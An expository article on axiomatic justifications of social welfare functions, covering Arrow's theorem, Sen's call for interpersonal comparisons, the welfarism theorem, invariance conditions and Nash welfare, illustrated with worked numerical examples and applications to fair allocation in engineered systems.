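# Axiomatic justifications of social welfare functions that compare people's utilities, and their use as fairness criteria

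## Why ranking outcomes for a group requires comparing people's welfare

A social welfare function is a rule for judging how good an outcome is for a group of people. It represents how well off each person would be as a number and combines these numbers into an overall assessment. Economists and philosophers use these functions to compare taxes, health programmes and other policies that help some people at the expense of others, and computer scientists use them as fairness criteria for algorithms.

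The best-known social welfare function adds up everyone's welfare. Another counts only the lowest individual welfare level, so an outcome is only as good as the life of whoever fares worst in it. Countless others are possible, and people's intuitions about them conflict. Theorists have therefore tried to choose among these functions indirectly, using axioms, which are general conditions that any acceptable function should meet. One example is that it should not matter which person holds which position. From the 1970s onward, they proved that a few axioms, combined with an assumption about which comparisons between people make sense, can rule out all but one function or a small family of functions.

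### Three people and three options

Suppose an official has to choose between three options, X, Y and Z, for a group of three people. The table shows how well off each person would be under each option, with higher numbers being better, and the results of combining these numbers in three ways.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 9 | 18 | 72 | 1 |
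| Y | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 120 | 4 |
| Z | 3 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 147 | 3 |

She would rank X first if she added the numbers, Z first if she multiplied them, and Y first if she went by each option's lowest number, a rule economists call maximin. She cannot appeal to unanimity either, because person 1 ranks the options Y, Z, X and the other two rank them X, Z, Y.

Choosing one of these rules over the others needs a justification, but the table already assumes that all three people's welfare can be measured on one scale, so that person 1's 4 under Y is less than person 2's 5. For several decades, most economists thought no one could legitimately draw up such a table.

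### Arrow's theorem

Earlier economists had compared people's welfare without much worry. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) traces the practice to Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, who wanted to judge the social interest by the total of everyone's utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others attacked such comparisons as unscientific. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Sen remarks that the natural complaint against the utilitarians would have been that a total ignores how utility is distributed. Economists instead stopped comparing people's welfare and continued to ignore distribution. They were left with each person's own ranking of the options and one criterion of improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, which says that a change is good if everybody gains from it. This gave them no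 way to rank X, Y and Z.

Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any rule could get further with rankings alone. He shared the view that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes him. Rather than test particular voting methods one by one, he wrote down what a rule should be like. In their modern form his conditions are these:

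- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- What comes out is a ranking of the options, possibly with ties but never going round in a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers A to B, then A ranks above B.
- How A and B rank against each other depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, that is, no person whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

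Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options no rule meets all five. Whoever insists on the first four gets a dictator.

Familiar methods each fail in some way. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majority voting between pairs produces a circle, because two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, avoids circles but fails the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters and four candidates in which B beats A by 11 points to 10. If one voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though that voter already preferred A to B and nobody's preference between the two has changed.

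The case of two people, Ann and Ben, shows why no cleverer method will work. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, Ben prefers B to A, and the group ranking puts A above B. The fourth condition then requires the same result whenever they disagree this way. Now suppose Ann ranks A first, B second and C third, while Ben puts B first and orders A and C however he likes. The group ranking puts A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because both of them prefer B to C. So A is above C, whatever Ben thinks about those two. Ann's preference therefore decides this pair too, and similar steps extend the result to every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

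Avoiding this requires every disagreement between Ann and Ben to end in a tie, but that leads to a contradiction. Eli Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, a commentary on Arrow's 1950 paper of the same name, gives a short argument. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and Ben ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so A and C must tie.

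Arrow called his conditions value judgements and did not consider them self-evident. One can reject any of them, and much of the literature after 1951 consists of attempts to do so, many of which led to new impossibility results.

### Sen's diagnosis

Sen proposed in 1970 that the trouble lay in the input, because an official who knows only people's rankings lacks information she needs. If person 1's numbers in the table change from 1, 4 and 3 to 91, 94 and 93, all three people still rank the options as before, but person 1 is now far better off than the other two under every option. The lowest number is now 8 under X, 7 under Z and 5 under Y, so an official who cares most about the worst off should switch from Y to X. But if she sees only the rankings, she cannot tell that anything has changed.

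In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is destitute, and someone proposes to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favor a transfer from Peter, and Peter would still oppose it. An evaluator who knows only their preferences therefore has to judge the two transfers alike.

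Voting rules also judge distributions badly because they don't compare people's welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, imagine three selfish people with equal claims to a cake. The first gets less than a third, and the other two split the rest equally. If the first person's share falls from 30 per cent to 10, the others' shares each rise from 35 per cent to 45. The change wins a majority vote, and the Borda count favours it too. That may be acceptable in politics, but it fails as a judgement about who should get what. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award makes the general point that doing without comparisons had "precluded saying anything worthwhile about inequality".

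To remedy this, Sen replaced each person's ranking with numerical utilities. The input to a rule is then a *utility profile*, a table of how well off each person would be under each option, like the nine utilities for X, Y and Z above. An option's *utility vector* lists everyone's utilities under that option, so Y's is (4, 5, 6). A *social welfare functional* is a rule that assigns an overall ranking of the options to every utility profile. One example is ranking options by the sum of everyone's utilities, which for the profile above yields X, then Z, then Y.

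Conditions like Arrow's carry over to this setting. The theorems mostly use three:

- *Strong Pareto*: an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. So (4, 5, 7) is better than (4, 5, 6).
- *Anonymity*: swapping people's positions does not change how good an outcome is. So (9, 8, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 8, 9). This excludes dictators, and a good deal else besides.
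- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on utilities under those two. If everyone's utility under Z fell to zero, X and Y would still rank against each other as before.

The sum meets all three conditions, as does the product if every utility is positive, so the impossibility no longer arises. Maximin meets the second and third but violates strong Pareto because it ranks (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 7) equally. A tie-breaking rule can fix this. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, calls Sen's diagnosis of Arrow's result the most influential.

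One of Sen's main findings, though, was that numerical utilities are not enough by themselves. Suppose each person's utilities measure how strongly he or she prefers one option to another, but nothing ties one person's scale to anyone else's. Then we could just as legitimately multiply person 1's utilities by ten, giving 10, 40 and 30. The sums become 27 for X, 51 for Y and 44 for Z, so Y moves from last place to first, even though the change of scale was supposed to mean nothing.

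A rule that ignores such changes of scale cannot use the sum of utilities. By independence, the choice between X and Y depends only on each person's utilities for those two outcomes. Stretching and shifting a scale can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so person 1's utilities of 1 and 4 could as well be 0 and 1,000. The rule can therefore use only how each person ranks X and Y, and Arrow's theorem applies again. To escape it in Sen's way, the evaluator needs utilities that she can compare between people, in their levels, in the size of gains and losses, or in both.

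### Whether comparisons are strictly necessary

For a while theorists took this to mean that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most of them now consider that view out of date, because one can keep Arrow's ban on comparisons and give up independence instead. The Borda count does this with rankings. Relative utilitarianism does it with numerical utilities, by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adding them up. Multiplying person 1's utilities by ten now makes no difference to the result.

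In the example, X wins under relative utilitarianism with a score of 2, against about 1.67 for Z and 1 for Y. Adding a fourth option that gives all three people utility 0 changes everyone's scale, even though nobody would choose that option. The scores become about 2.40 for Z, 2.29 for Y and 2.25 for X, so X drops from first to last among the original three. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that Arrow objected to the method on these grounds.

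Baccelli thinks such rules still compare people, but indirectly. Relative utilitarianism measures each person's gain relative to the distance between that person's worst and best options, then compares the results across people. He finds something similar in rules that multiply utilities. Where utilities are positive and zero has a fixed meaning for each person, these rules can satisfy Arrow's conditions and independence even if everyone's unit is arbitrary, but they do so using ratios, which are comparable across people. He would therefore broaden the old claim to say that some comparison between people is necessary, though not always a direct comparison of welfare. That seems right, because treating everyone's distance from worst to best as equal is a substantive view about how people compare. It is not an obviously attractive view, since it gives a person with little at stake the same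 weight as a person with everything at stake.

### What the numbers stand for

"Utility" in this literature means how well off a person is in the evaluator's view, not a vote or a report that the person submits. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explicitly describe a planner who makes "social welfare judgements" rather than one who chairs a committee. A committee has to accept its members' preferences as given and worry about members who misstate them, while an evaluator may use whatever she knows. A person can consistently approve of a voting procedure and deplore the law it produced, and Arrow's restriction to people's rankings of outcomes is much more plausible for elections than for judging social welfare.

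The numbers can also measure things other than happiness or satisfied desires, and d'Aspremont and Gevers mention life expectancy and the range of a person's opportunities in their later survey. They acknowledge that this flexibility leaves someone to fill in the table before any theorem applies. If the options are distributions of income, for example, the utilities depend on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer, and that rate largely determines how much equality the sum will favour. Rational people can disagree completely about the rate, and the theory offers little help in settling the disagreement.

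Even with an agreed table, the three conditions above do not decide between X, Y and Z. Strong Pareto does not rank them, because each option is worse than each of the others for somebody. Adding anonymity does not help, because even when each vector is sorted from lowest to highest, none is at least as high as another at every place. Choosing between them therefore requires further conditions. Sen calls the procedure an "exercise in brinkmanship". Theorists add conditions one at a time, each of which eliminates some rules, and try to stop when a single rule is left, since one condition too many brings back an impossibility. The remaining rule depends on which conditions they add, so a case for X, Y or Z is only as good as the reasons for accepting the conditions that lead to it.

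## How two axioms reduce the problem to ranking lists of utilities

A social welfare functional has to rank the options for every possible table of utilities. It could rank by the sum of utilities for one table and by the lowest utility for another, or favour whichever option is the status quo. Two axioms rule this out. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives, from the list above. The other, *Pareto indifference*, requires two options to be ranked as equally good if everyone is equally well off under both. D'Aspremont and Gevers treat it as part of strong Pareto.

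The result is called the welfarism theorem. Suppose there are at least three options and the functional has an unrestricted domain, meaning that it must handle every possible utility profile. Then it satisfies Pareto indifference and independence if and only if a single *welfare ordering*, a ranking of all utility vectors regardless of which options they come from, determines all its rankings. Option A is at least as good as option B exactly when A's vector ranks at least as high as B's. *Welfarism* is the view that options should be ranked in this way, only by the utilities people have under them.

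One direction is easy to prove. If a functional orders any two options by the positions of their utility vectors in a fixed ranking, then options with identical vectors tie and third options don't affect the comparison. The converse takes some work.

### The proof by a third option

Let **a** be the vector (1, 8, 9) and **b** be (4, 5, 6), and suppose a functional ranks X above Y when X has **a** and Y has **b**. This may be because **a** is the better vector. But if the ranking depends on something else about X, then X could still rank above Y after the two options swap vectors. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that X cannot stay on top after the swap, using a third option, Z, to hold a copy of one vector while the other options' vectors change.

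| Profile | X | Y | Z | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | **b** | anything | X is above Y, by assumption |
| 2 | **a** | **b** | **a** | X is still above Y, by independence. X and Z tie, by Pareto indifference, so Z is above Y |
| 3 | **b** | **b** | **a** | Z is still above Y, by independence. X and Y now tie, so Z is above X |
| 4 | **b** | **a** | **a** | Z is still above X, by independence. Y and Z now tie, so Y is above X |
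| 5 | **b** | **a** | anything | Y is still above X, by independence |

Between profiles 1 and 5, the two options swap vectors and their ranking reverses. Similar but shorter chains cover the cases where the vectors move to one or two new options. So the options' names don't affect the ranking, a property economists call neutrality.

The welfare ordering ranks **a** above **b** if, in some profile, the functional ranks an option with utility vector **a** above an option with utility vector **b**. Neutrality guarantees that no other profile reverses this ranking. The ordering also has no cycles, because for any three vectors, some profile assigns them to X, Y and Z, and the functional's ranking of that profile has no cycles.

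The argument relies on having at least three options because it needs a third to hold the copied vector. With only two, a functional could rank X and Y as equally good when their vectors are identical and X as better in every other case. This satisfies both axioms but still favours X because of its label. The argument also relies on the unrestricted domain because each step gives an option whatever vector is needed, however implausible for that option.

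*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings the theory to engineers who automate the sharing of things like grid capacity and road space. It uses a version that yields a formula as well as an ordering. The paper assumes independence, continuity (very small changes in utilities cannot reverse a strict ranking) and the requirement that an option better for everybody is better overall. Some continuous function of the individual costs then reproduces the entire ranking, so the engineer's problem becomes choosing that function.

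### What a welfare ordering ignores

Under a welfare ordering, two options tie if they give each person the same utility, however else they differ. A broken promise or violated right counts against an option only if it lowers someone's utility. It also makes no difference whether people deserve their utility, or whether they get it from honest work or from watching a rival's humiliation. A welfare ordering can still give priority to the worse off, as maximin does, because this requires only information about utilities. It can also favour particular people, for example by counting person 1's utility twice, unless we add the separate axiom of anonymity.

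On an unrestricted domain, the two axioms prevent the functional's ranking from depending on anything but utilities, even when profiles record other facts, such as whether a promise was kept. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) prove this in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*. Their profiles include social facts about each option, such as whether the press is free, and personal ones, such as whether someone works hard. They relax independence to match, so that the ranking of two options may depend on everything the profile records about those two.

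With four options the argument is short. Suppose X keeps a promise and has vector **a**, while Y breaks it and has **b**. By independence, the ranking of X and Y doesn't depend on the vectors or facts of the other two options. So let Z have **a** but break the promise, and let W have **b** but keep it. By Pareto indifference, X ties with Z and Y ties with W, so Z and W rank as X and Y do. Now change the facts about X and Y to match those about Z and W. By independence, the ranking of Z and W stays the same, and by Pareto indifference, X and Y still rank as Z and W do. So X and Y rank as they did at the start, although Y now keeps the promise and X breaks it.

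Most of the reduction to utilities comes from Pareto indifference. If each person has the same utility in two options, the axiom rules out using a promise to decide between them. The rest of the proof extends this to options that differ in utility for some people. Anyone who thinks promises matter in their own right should therefore object to Pareto indifference.

The proof also needs every combination of facts and utilities to be possible. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which only two descriptions of the facts are possible, and they differ on every option. Independence then never requires the rankings under the two descriptions to match, so a functional for two people could add utilities under one and give triple weight to the worse-off person under the other. Critics might say that some combinations are impossible because, for example, an extreme disability may limit how well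 a life can go. Blackorby and colleagues reply that profiles are meant to test a functional, and that unlikely ones can do this too.

Blackorby and colleagues' framework also improves the case for anonymity. The usual axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when people's utilities are swapped and all other facts are left in place, which already assumes that hard-working people have no special claim. Blackorby and colleagues swap the personal facts along with the utilities. This version rules out only favouritism towards a person as such, and together with the other axioms it still leads to an anonymous welfare ordering.

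### Sen's objection

Sen thinks that welfarism leaves out too much, and in 1979 he used an example to argue against Pareto indifference. Person 1 is poor and hungry, and person 2 is rich. One option moves food from person 2 to person 1. In another, person 1 gets no food, but he is a sadist and the state lets him torture person 2. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) gives the utility numbers for this example.

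| | No change | Food transfer | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The food transfer raises both the total and the lowest utility, so most welfarists will call it an improvement. But the torture leads to the same utilities, so they must call it an equally large improvement. Sen concludes that we must reject Pareto indifference.

Blackorby and colleagues first dispute the utility numbers in Sen's torture case, arguing that torture victims suffer for years, that sadistic pleasure does not replace food, and that a law permitting torture would make many other people behave worse. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, argues more generally that most objections to welfarism rest on mistaking things that usually promote welfare for things that are valuable in themselves. Ng's argument may well explain why the case is so repellent, but it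 is a weak defence of the axiom. The proof of the welfarism theorem depends on far-fetched profiles, so its defenders can hardly dismiss such profiles when Sen uses them.

Their better reply is that if the official ranks the food transfer above the torture, she is calling an option better although it is better for nobody. If the utilities under torture were 71 and 81, ranking the transfer higher would mean choosing an option that is worse for both people. Sen's critics find this unacceptable, but his supporters can accept it because they think things other than welfare matter.

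Ng argues directly for welfarism. He says that nothing matters morally in a world without conscious beings, or in a world whose conscious beings can perceive but cannot feel happy or miserable. He infers that in our world, too, things matter only through their effects on happiness and misery. This inference is doubtful, because promises might matter only among beings who can suffer, yet matter to them for reasons other than suffering.

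Another response is to broaden the measure of well-being. Blackorby and colleagues favour accounts that include autonomy, liberty, understanding and good relationships alongside pleasure. They would also judge a person's interests by what he or she would want if fully informed and perhaps autonomous, which addresses Sen's worry that oppressed people learn to want little. Even Sen's "capabilities", the opportunities a person has to do and be various things, could be included. On an account like this, the torture victim's utility is presumably far below 80. But as the measure includes more, welfarism excludes less and the official's table becomes harder to fill in. Some wrongs are also difficult to include. If the official breaks a promise to someone who has since died, she can count it only by supposing that events after death affect how well a life went. Blackorby and colleagues say that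 welfarism can accommodate this view, though they do not hold it themselves.

Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) suggests a more modest reading, on which "better" means only better with respect to well-being. Pareto indifference is then close to a truism. The food transfer and the torture are equally good in that respect, but the torture can still be much worse overall. This seems the most defensible way to read the theorem, and it makes the later results useful to people who are not welfarists. However, a welfare ordering no longer determines what to do. Someone still has to decide how to weigh promises and desert against welfare, and whether rights limit what an official or an automated system may choose.

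### Whether third options are irrelevant

Independence is the more contested axiom among economists. Hall and colleagues defend it with an example in which the numbers are costs, so lower is better. Two people face three options, x = (2, 4), y = (4, 2) and z = (3, 3). A designer divides each person's cost by its range, the gap between that person's highest and lowest cost, and adds the results. Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie at 3. If z changes to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and x wins with 4/3 against 5/3 for y, though neither x nor y has changed. Hall and colleagues object that anyone who can alter how z is evaluated can control the choice between x and y.

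Nebel gives a case where the trouble comes from the zero point. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and an official can either benefit both by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. The official adds the square roots of their utilities, which favours the worse off, and sets zero at the lowest level anyone reaches under any option. The vectors (1, 1) and (0, 3) score 2 and about 1.73, so she helps both. Then someone adds an option that would make both 100 units worse off. This lowers the zero point by 100, so the vectors become (101, 101) and (100, 103), which score about 20.10 and 20.15, and she now helps only Bob. It seems absurd that adding an option nobody would want should change her choice.

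Rules that multiply people's gains over a benchmark violate independence more mildly, because comparing two outcomes requires the utilities of only one other outcome, the benchmark. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), on traffic control, adopts a "partial" independence that allows for this.

The case against independence starts with how utilities are measured. Suppose the official can observe only people's preferences, including their preferences between gambles. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain how she could measure the strength of those preferences. If Ann finds B exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of her best option and a 10 per cent chance of her worst, B gets 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is defined relative to her best and worst options, so the official cannot know how strongly Ann prefers one option to another without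 referring to others. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, conclude that if comparisons between people have to rest on such evidence, independence "must be violated". They weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the strength of preferences count, and prove that relative utilitarianism, the rescale-and-add rule described earlier, is the only rule that meets the weakened conditions.

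*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) has an example that shows why the sizes of utility differences matter. One person's rescaled utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has the highest total, beating the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3. Both people still rank these two options as they did before, so Arrow's condition forbids the switch. But the first person now loses only half as much from it, which is a good reason to switch.

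Arrow's own example against the method has three people. Two of them give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the third gives them 0.5, 1 and 0, so B beats A by 2.8 to 2.5. If C is removed, rescaling gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, and A wins by 2 to 1. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, replies that if the original numbers measured how much people really wanted A and B, removing C would not change them, and B would still be better. On his analysis, the example shows a flaw in rescaling as a voting method, where ballots limit what people can express, but does not undermine the idea that strength of preference matters.

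Lehtinen's reply points to an ambiguity in the dispute. Arrow's independence restricts the evaluator to people's rankings of the two options, whereas the version in the welfarism theorem lets her use their utilities for those two. If she has utilities that she can compare between people, third options add no information, and she loses little by accepting the theorem's version. If she has only rankings, third options may be her best evidence. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that a rational and sympathetic observer who has only rankings ought to violate Arrow's condition, because where people place the other options hints at how much they care. Someone who puts ten options between A and B probably sees a bigger difference than someone who ranks them side by side. Pearce quotes Sen's doubt that this inference is sound, since many options can fall within a small gap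 while a large gap contains none. The placement of other options is therefore weak evidence, but it still has some value.

So giving up independence is mostly a way to get comparisons the evaluator lacks. This fits Baccelli's view that such rules still compare people indirectly. The comparisons are rough. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the 0-to-1 scale treats people as equally capable of well-being "even if they do not" have the same capacities, but defend it as an ethical judgement.

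When people report their own utilities, rescaling stops anyone from dominating the ranking by reporting enormous numbers, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) observes. But it also leaves the ranking open to manipulation through the list of options. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reduces that danger by setting each person's scale using only options on the Pareto frontier, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Adding an option that is worse for everybody than an existing one then changes nothing. This would deal with the gratuitous threat to Ann and Bob, but not with Hall and colleagues' example, where z = (1, 8) is the best option for one of the two people and so still affects the scales.

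## Which comparisons are allowed, and what each permits

A welfare ordering ranks lists of numbers, and it is possible to read more into those numbers than the official knows. If person 1 has 1 under X and person 2 has 8, then person 2 looks better off, seven units better off, and eight times as well off. The official may have evidence only that person 2 is better off.

Temperature raises the same problem. It makes little sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 15°C on either scale. A statement about temperature has a factual basis only if it stays true when we switch scales.

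Economists apply this test to utilities by asking which changes to the numbers would still fit the official's evidence, and requiring the ranking of the options to stay the same under all of them. This requirement is called an *invariance condition*. For example, if she knows only who is better off than whom, she could replace every utility with its square root and describe the same facts. A rule that then ranks the options differently must depend on something she doesn't know.

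Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, represents an official's limited knowledge of people's utilities by sorting all possible utility profiles into groups and treating the profiles in a group alike. The less the official knows, the larger the groups and the fewer rules she can use. D'Aspremont and Gevers give a formula for the number of groups. With three people, three options and no ties, an official who knows only each person's ranking can tell apart 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 groups. If she can also compare utility levels between people, she can tell apart 362,880.

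The table lists the main cases. It assumes the welfarism theorem's axioms and a Pareto condition, and a and aᵢ stand for positive numbers.

| What the official can compare | Permitted changes to person i's utility u | A statement that stays meaningful | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people, ordinal utilities | Any increasing function, different for each person | Person 1 is better off under Y than under X | Dictatorship |
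| Nothing between people, cardinal utilities | aᵢu + bᵢ | Person 1 gains more from a move from X to Z than from Z to Y | Dictatorship, or a product of gains if one benchmark outcome may count |
| Ratios within each person's own scale | aᵢu | Person 1 is four times as well off under Y as under X | A product of utilities, if all are positive |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Under X, person 1 is worse off than person 2 | Rules that look at one position, such as maximin, and leximin, which breaks maximin's ties |
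| Units | au + bᵢ | From X to Y, person 1 gains as much as person 2 loses | The sum, possibly weighted |
| Levels and units (full comparability) | au + b | The gap between persons 1 and 2 is wider under X than under Y | The mean, adjusted for how far people are from it |
| Ratios between people (ratio-scale comparability) | au | Under X, person 2 is eight times as well off as person 1 | All of the above and others, including generalised means |

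### How the three rules respond

The official's three rules (the sum, the product and maximin) differ in which changes of scale leave their rankings unchanged. Here are their first choices among X = (1, 8, 9), Y = (4, 5, 6) and Z = (3, 7, 7) after four changes of scale.

| Change | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Z | Y |
| Add 5 to person 1's utilities | X | X | Z |
| Take square roots of all utilities | Z | Z | Y |
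| Multiply person 1's utilities by 10 | Y | Z | X |
| Add 10 to everyone's utilities | X | X | Y |

Adding 5 to person 1's utilities does not change any gain or loss, so X still has the largest sum. But person 1 is no longer the worst off under Y, and maximin now selects Z instead of Y. An official who can compare only gains and losses therefore cannot use maximin.

Taking square roots of the utilities has the opposite effect. It preserves the order of all nine utilities, so maximin still selects Y. But it shrinks differences between high utilities more than differences between low ones. Moving from X to Z originally gave person 1 a gain of 2 and the others a combined loss of 3. After the transformation, the gain is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.54, so Z has the highest sum instead of X.

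Multiplying person 1's utilities by 10 also multiplies each option's product by 10, so Z stays first. But the ranking by product does depend on where zero lies. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities raises X's product to 3,762 and Z's to 3,757, so X overtakes Z.

A rule must make the same choice after every permitted transformation of the utilities. Taking the square root of everyone's utility doesn't change which option has the largest product. But the product rule still fails if the official knows only how utility levels compare, because adding 10 to everyone's utility also preserves their order and can change which option has the largest product.

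### Why cardinal utilities don't help by themselves

Utilities that reflect people's choices between gambles are cardinal, meaning that only each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. If the official accepts independence, these utilities are no more useful to her than rankings. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, comparing two gains takes at least three of a person's utilities, and independence lets her use only two of them when she ranks two options. Changing the zero and unit can turn those two into any other two in the same order, so only each person's ranking is left, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) prove in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

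In a diagram with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, a vertical and a horizontal line through the point (5, 5) divide the plane into quarters. By the Pareto condition, every point in the upper right quarter is better than (5, 5), and every point in the lower left is worse.

In the lower right quarter, Ann is better off and Ben is worse off than at (5, 5). All the points there must compare with (5, 5) in the same way, because changes of scale can turn any of them into any other while leaving (5, 5) unchanged. For example, replacing Ann's utilities u with 4u − 15 and Ben's with u/4 + 15/4 turns (6, 1) into (9, 4). The points cannot all tie with (5, 5), because (6, 1) and (7, 2) would then tie with each other, even though (7, 2) is better for both people. So either every point in the quarter is better than (5, 5) or every point is worse.

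Suppose the lower right quarter is better than (5, 5). Subtracting 1 from Ann's utilities and adding 4 to Ben's turns (6, 1) into (5, 5) and (5, 5) into (4, 9). Since (6, 1) was better than (5, 5), (5, 5) must be better than (4, 9), and therefore better than everything in the upper left quarter. So everything to the right of the vertical line is better than (5, 5), and everything to its left is worse. Ann is then a dictator, and Ben's utility can matter only when she is indifferent. If the lower right quarter is instead worse than (5, 5), the same argument makes Ben the dictator.

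For larger groups, d'Aspremont and Gevers start from a weighted sum of utilities, which the rule must follow because each person's zero can be shifted freely (the next section explains why). Suppose two people both have positive weights, and in some choice the first person's weighted gain slightly exceeds the second's weighted loss. Multiplying the second person's utilities by a thousand reverses the result, although such rescaling is not supposed to affect it. So only one person can have a positive weight.

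If we also require anonymity, (0, 1) and (1, 0) must tie in the two-person case. Changes of scale turn this pair into any other pair about which Ann and Ben disagree, so every disagreement must end in a tie. This contradicts the Pareto condition, as it did with rankings alone. An official who wants to treat people alike without comparing their utilities therefore has to give up the Pareto condition and rank all options equally.

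### Nash welfare from a benchmark

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that relaxing independence to partial independence avoids this result. Under partial independence, one fixed benchmark outcome also counts, so the official has a third utility for each person, which is just enough to compare that person's gains.

The rest follows in two steps. Measuring everyone's gain from the benchmark removes each person's arbitrary zero. What remains is the arbitrary unit, which multiplies all of a person's gains by the same unknown number. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the rule must stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's logarithms. With continuity and strong Pareto, only weighted sums of the logarithms do so, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the gains. If anonymity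 makes the weights equal, the official ranks options by

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person i's utility under the benchmark. This is *Nash welfare*, which takes its name from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Without anonymity, each factor may have its own exponent.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, use a two-player game to illustrate the advantage of multiplying payoffs over adding them. They measure how much welfare selfish play loses by dividing the best achievable welfare by the welfare that selfish players reach. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, this ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. Tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change how either player behaves, but it raises the ratio to 13/8, or about 1.63. If welfare is the product of payoffs, the ratio is 9/4 before and after the change.

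Hall and colleagues apply the rule to households that sell solar power to a grid that cannot take all of it. Household i loses θᵢ, in money or comfort, for every unit the operator turns away, and the operator doesn't know the θs. If the benchmark is that the grid accepts nothing, a household with xᵢ accepted units gains θᵢxᵢ. When these gains are multiplied together, the θs form a single factor that is the same for every option, so the operator can ignore them and maximise the product of the accepted amounts.

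However, the benchmark matters a great deal, as we can see by keeping everyone's utilities under X, Y and Z the same and changing only what would happen under the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Product for X | Product for Y | Product for Z | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 72 | 120 | 147 | Z |
| (−5, 0, 0) | 432 | 270 | 392 | X |
| (0, −5, −5) | 182 | 440 | 432 | Y |

In the second row, person 1's fallback is worse than before, and the choice moves to X, the worst of the three options for person 1. In the third row, the others' fallbacks are worse, and the choice moves to Y, the worst option for both of them. This makes sense in bargaining, where people who would suffer most from a breakdown tend to concede the most. It is much less attractive as a principle of fairness, especially if the fallback is unjust. Engineers often have an obvious candidate for the benchmark, such as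 no service, but they still need a reason to let how well people would do under it affect what they get.

The benchmark must also be below every option for everyone. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the rule does not cover options that leave someone at or below it. An arbitrary zero cannot replace the benchmark, even if it is common to everyone. Suppose the official may add the same number to everyone's utilities and may multiply each person's utilities separately. She can add 1 to everyone's utilities, double person 1's, and then subtract 1 from everyone's. This changes person 1's utility from u to 2u + 1 and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so only person 1's zero has moved.

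D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that such steps can produce every change in the second row of the first table, so the common zero adds no information.

### Roberts's form under full comparability

An official who can compare both levels and gains has many more rules to choose from. Roberts worked out their general form in 1980. With continuity and a Pareto condition, welfare equals

m + g(u₁ − m, u₂ − m, …, uₙ − m),

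where m is the mean utility and g is a function of people's deviations from it. When all deviations double, g doubles too, and likewise for any other positive multiple.

To see why, let e be the utility level such that everyone having e would be as good as the actual utility vector. Continuity and Pareto guarantee that there is exactly one such level, so we can use it to measure welfare. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities must raise e by 10, and doubling everyone's utilities must double e, because these changes are permitted and leave the equal and actual vectors equally good. So e is the mean plus the value of e for everyone's deviations from the mean, and that value is g.

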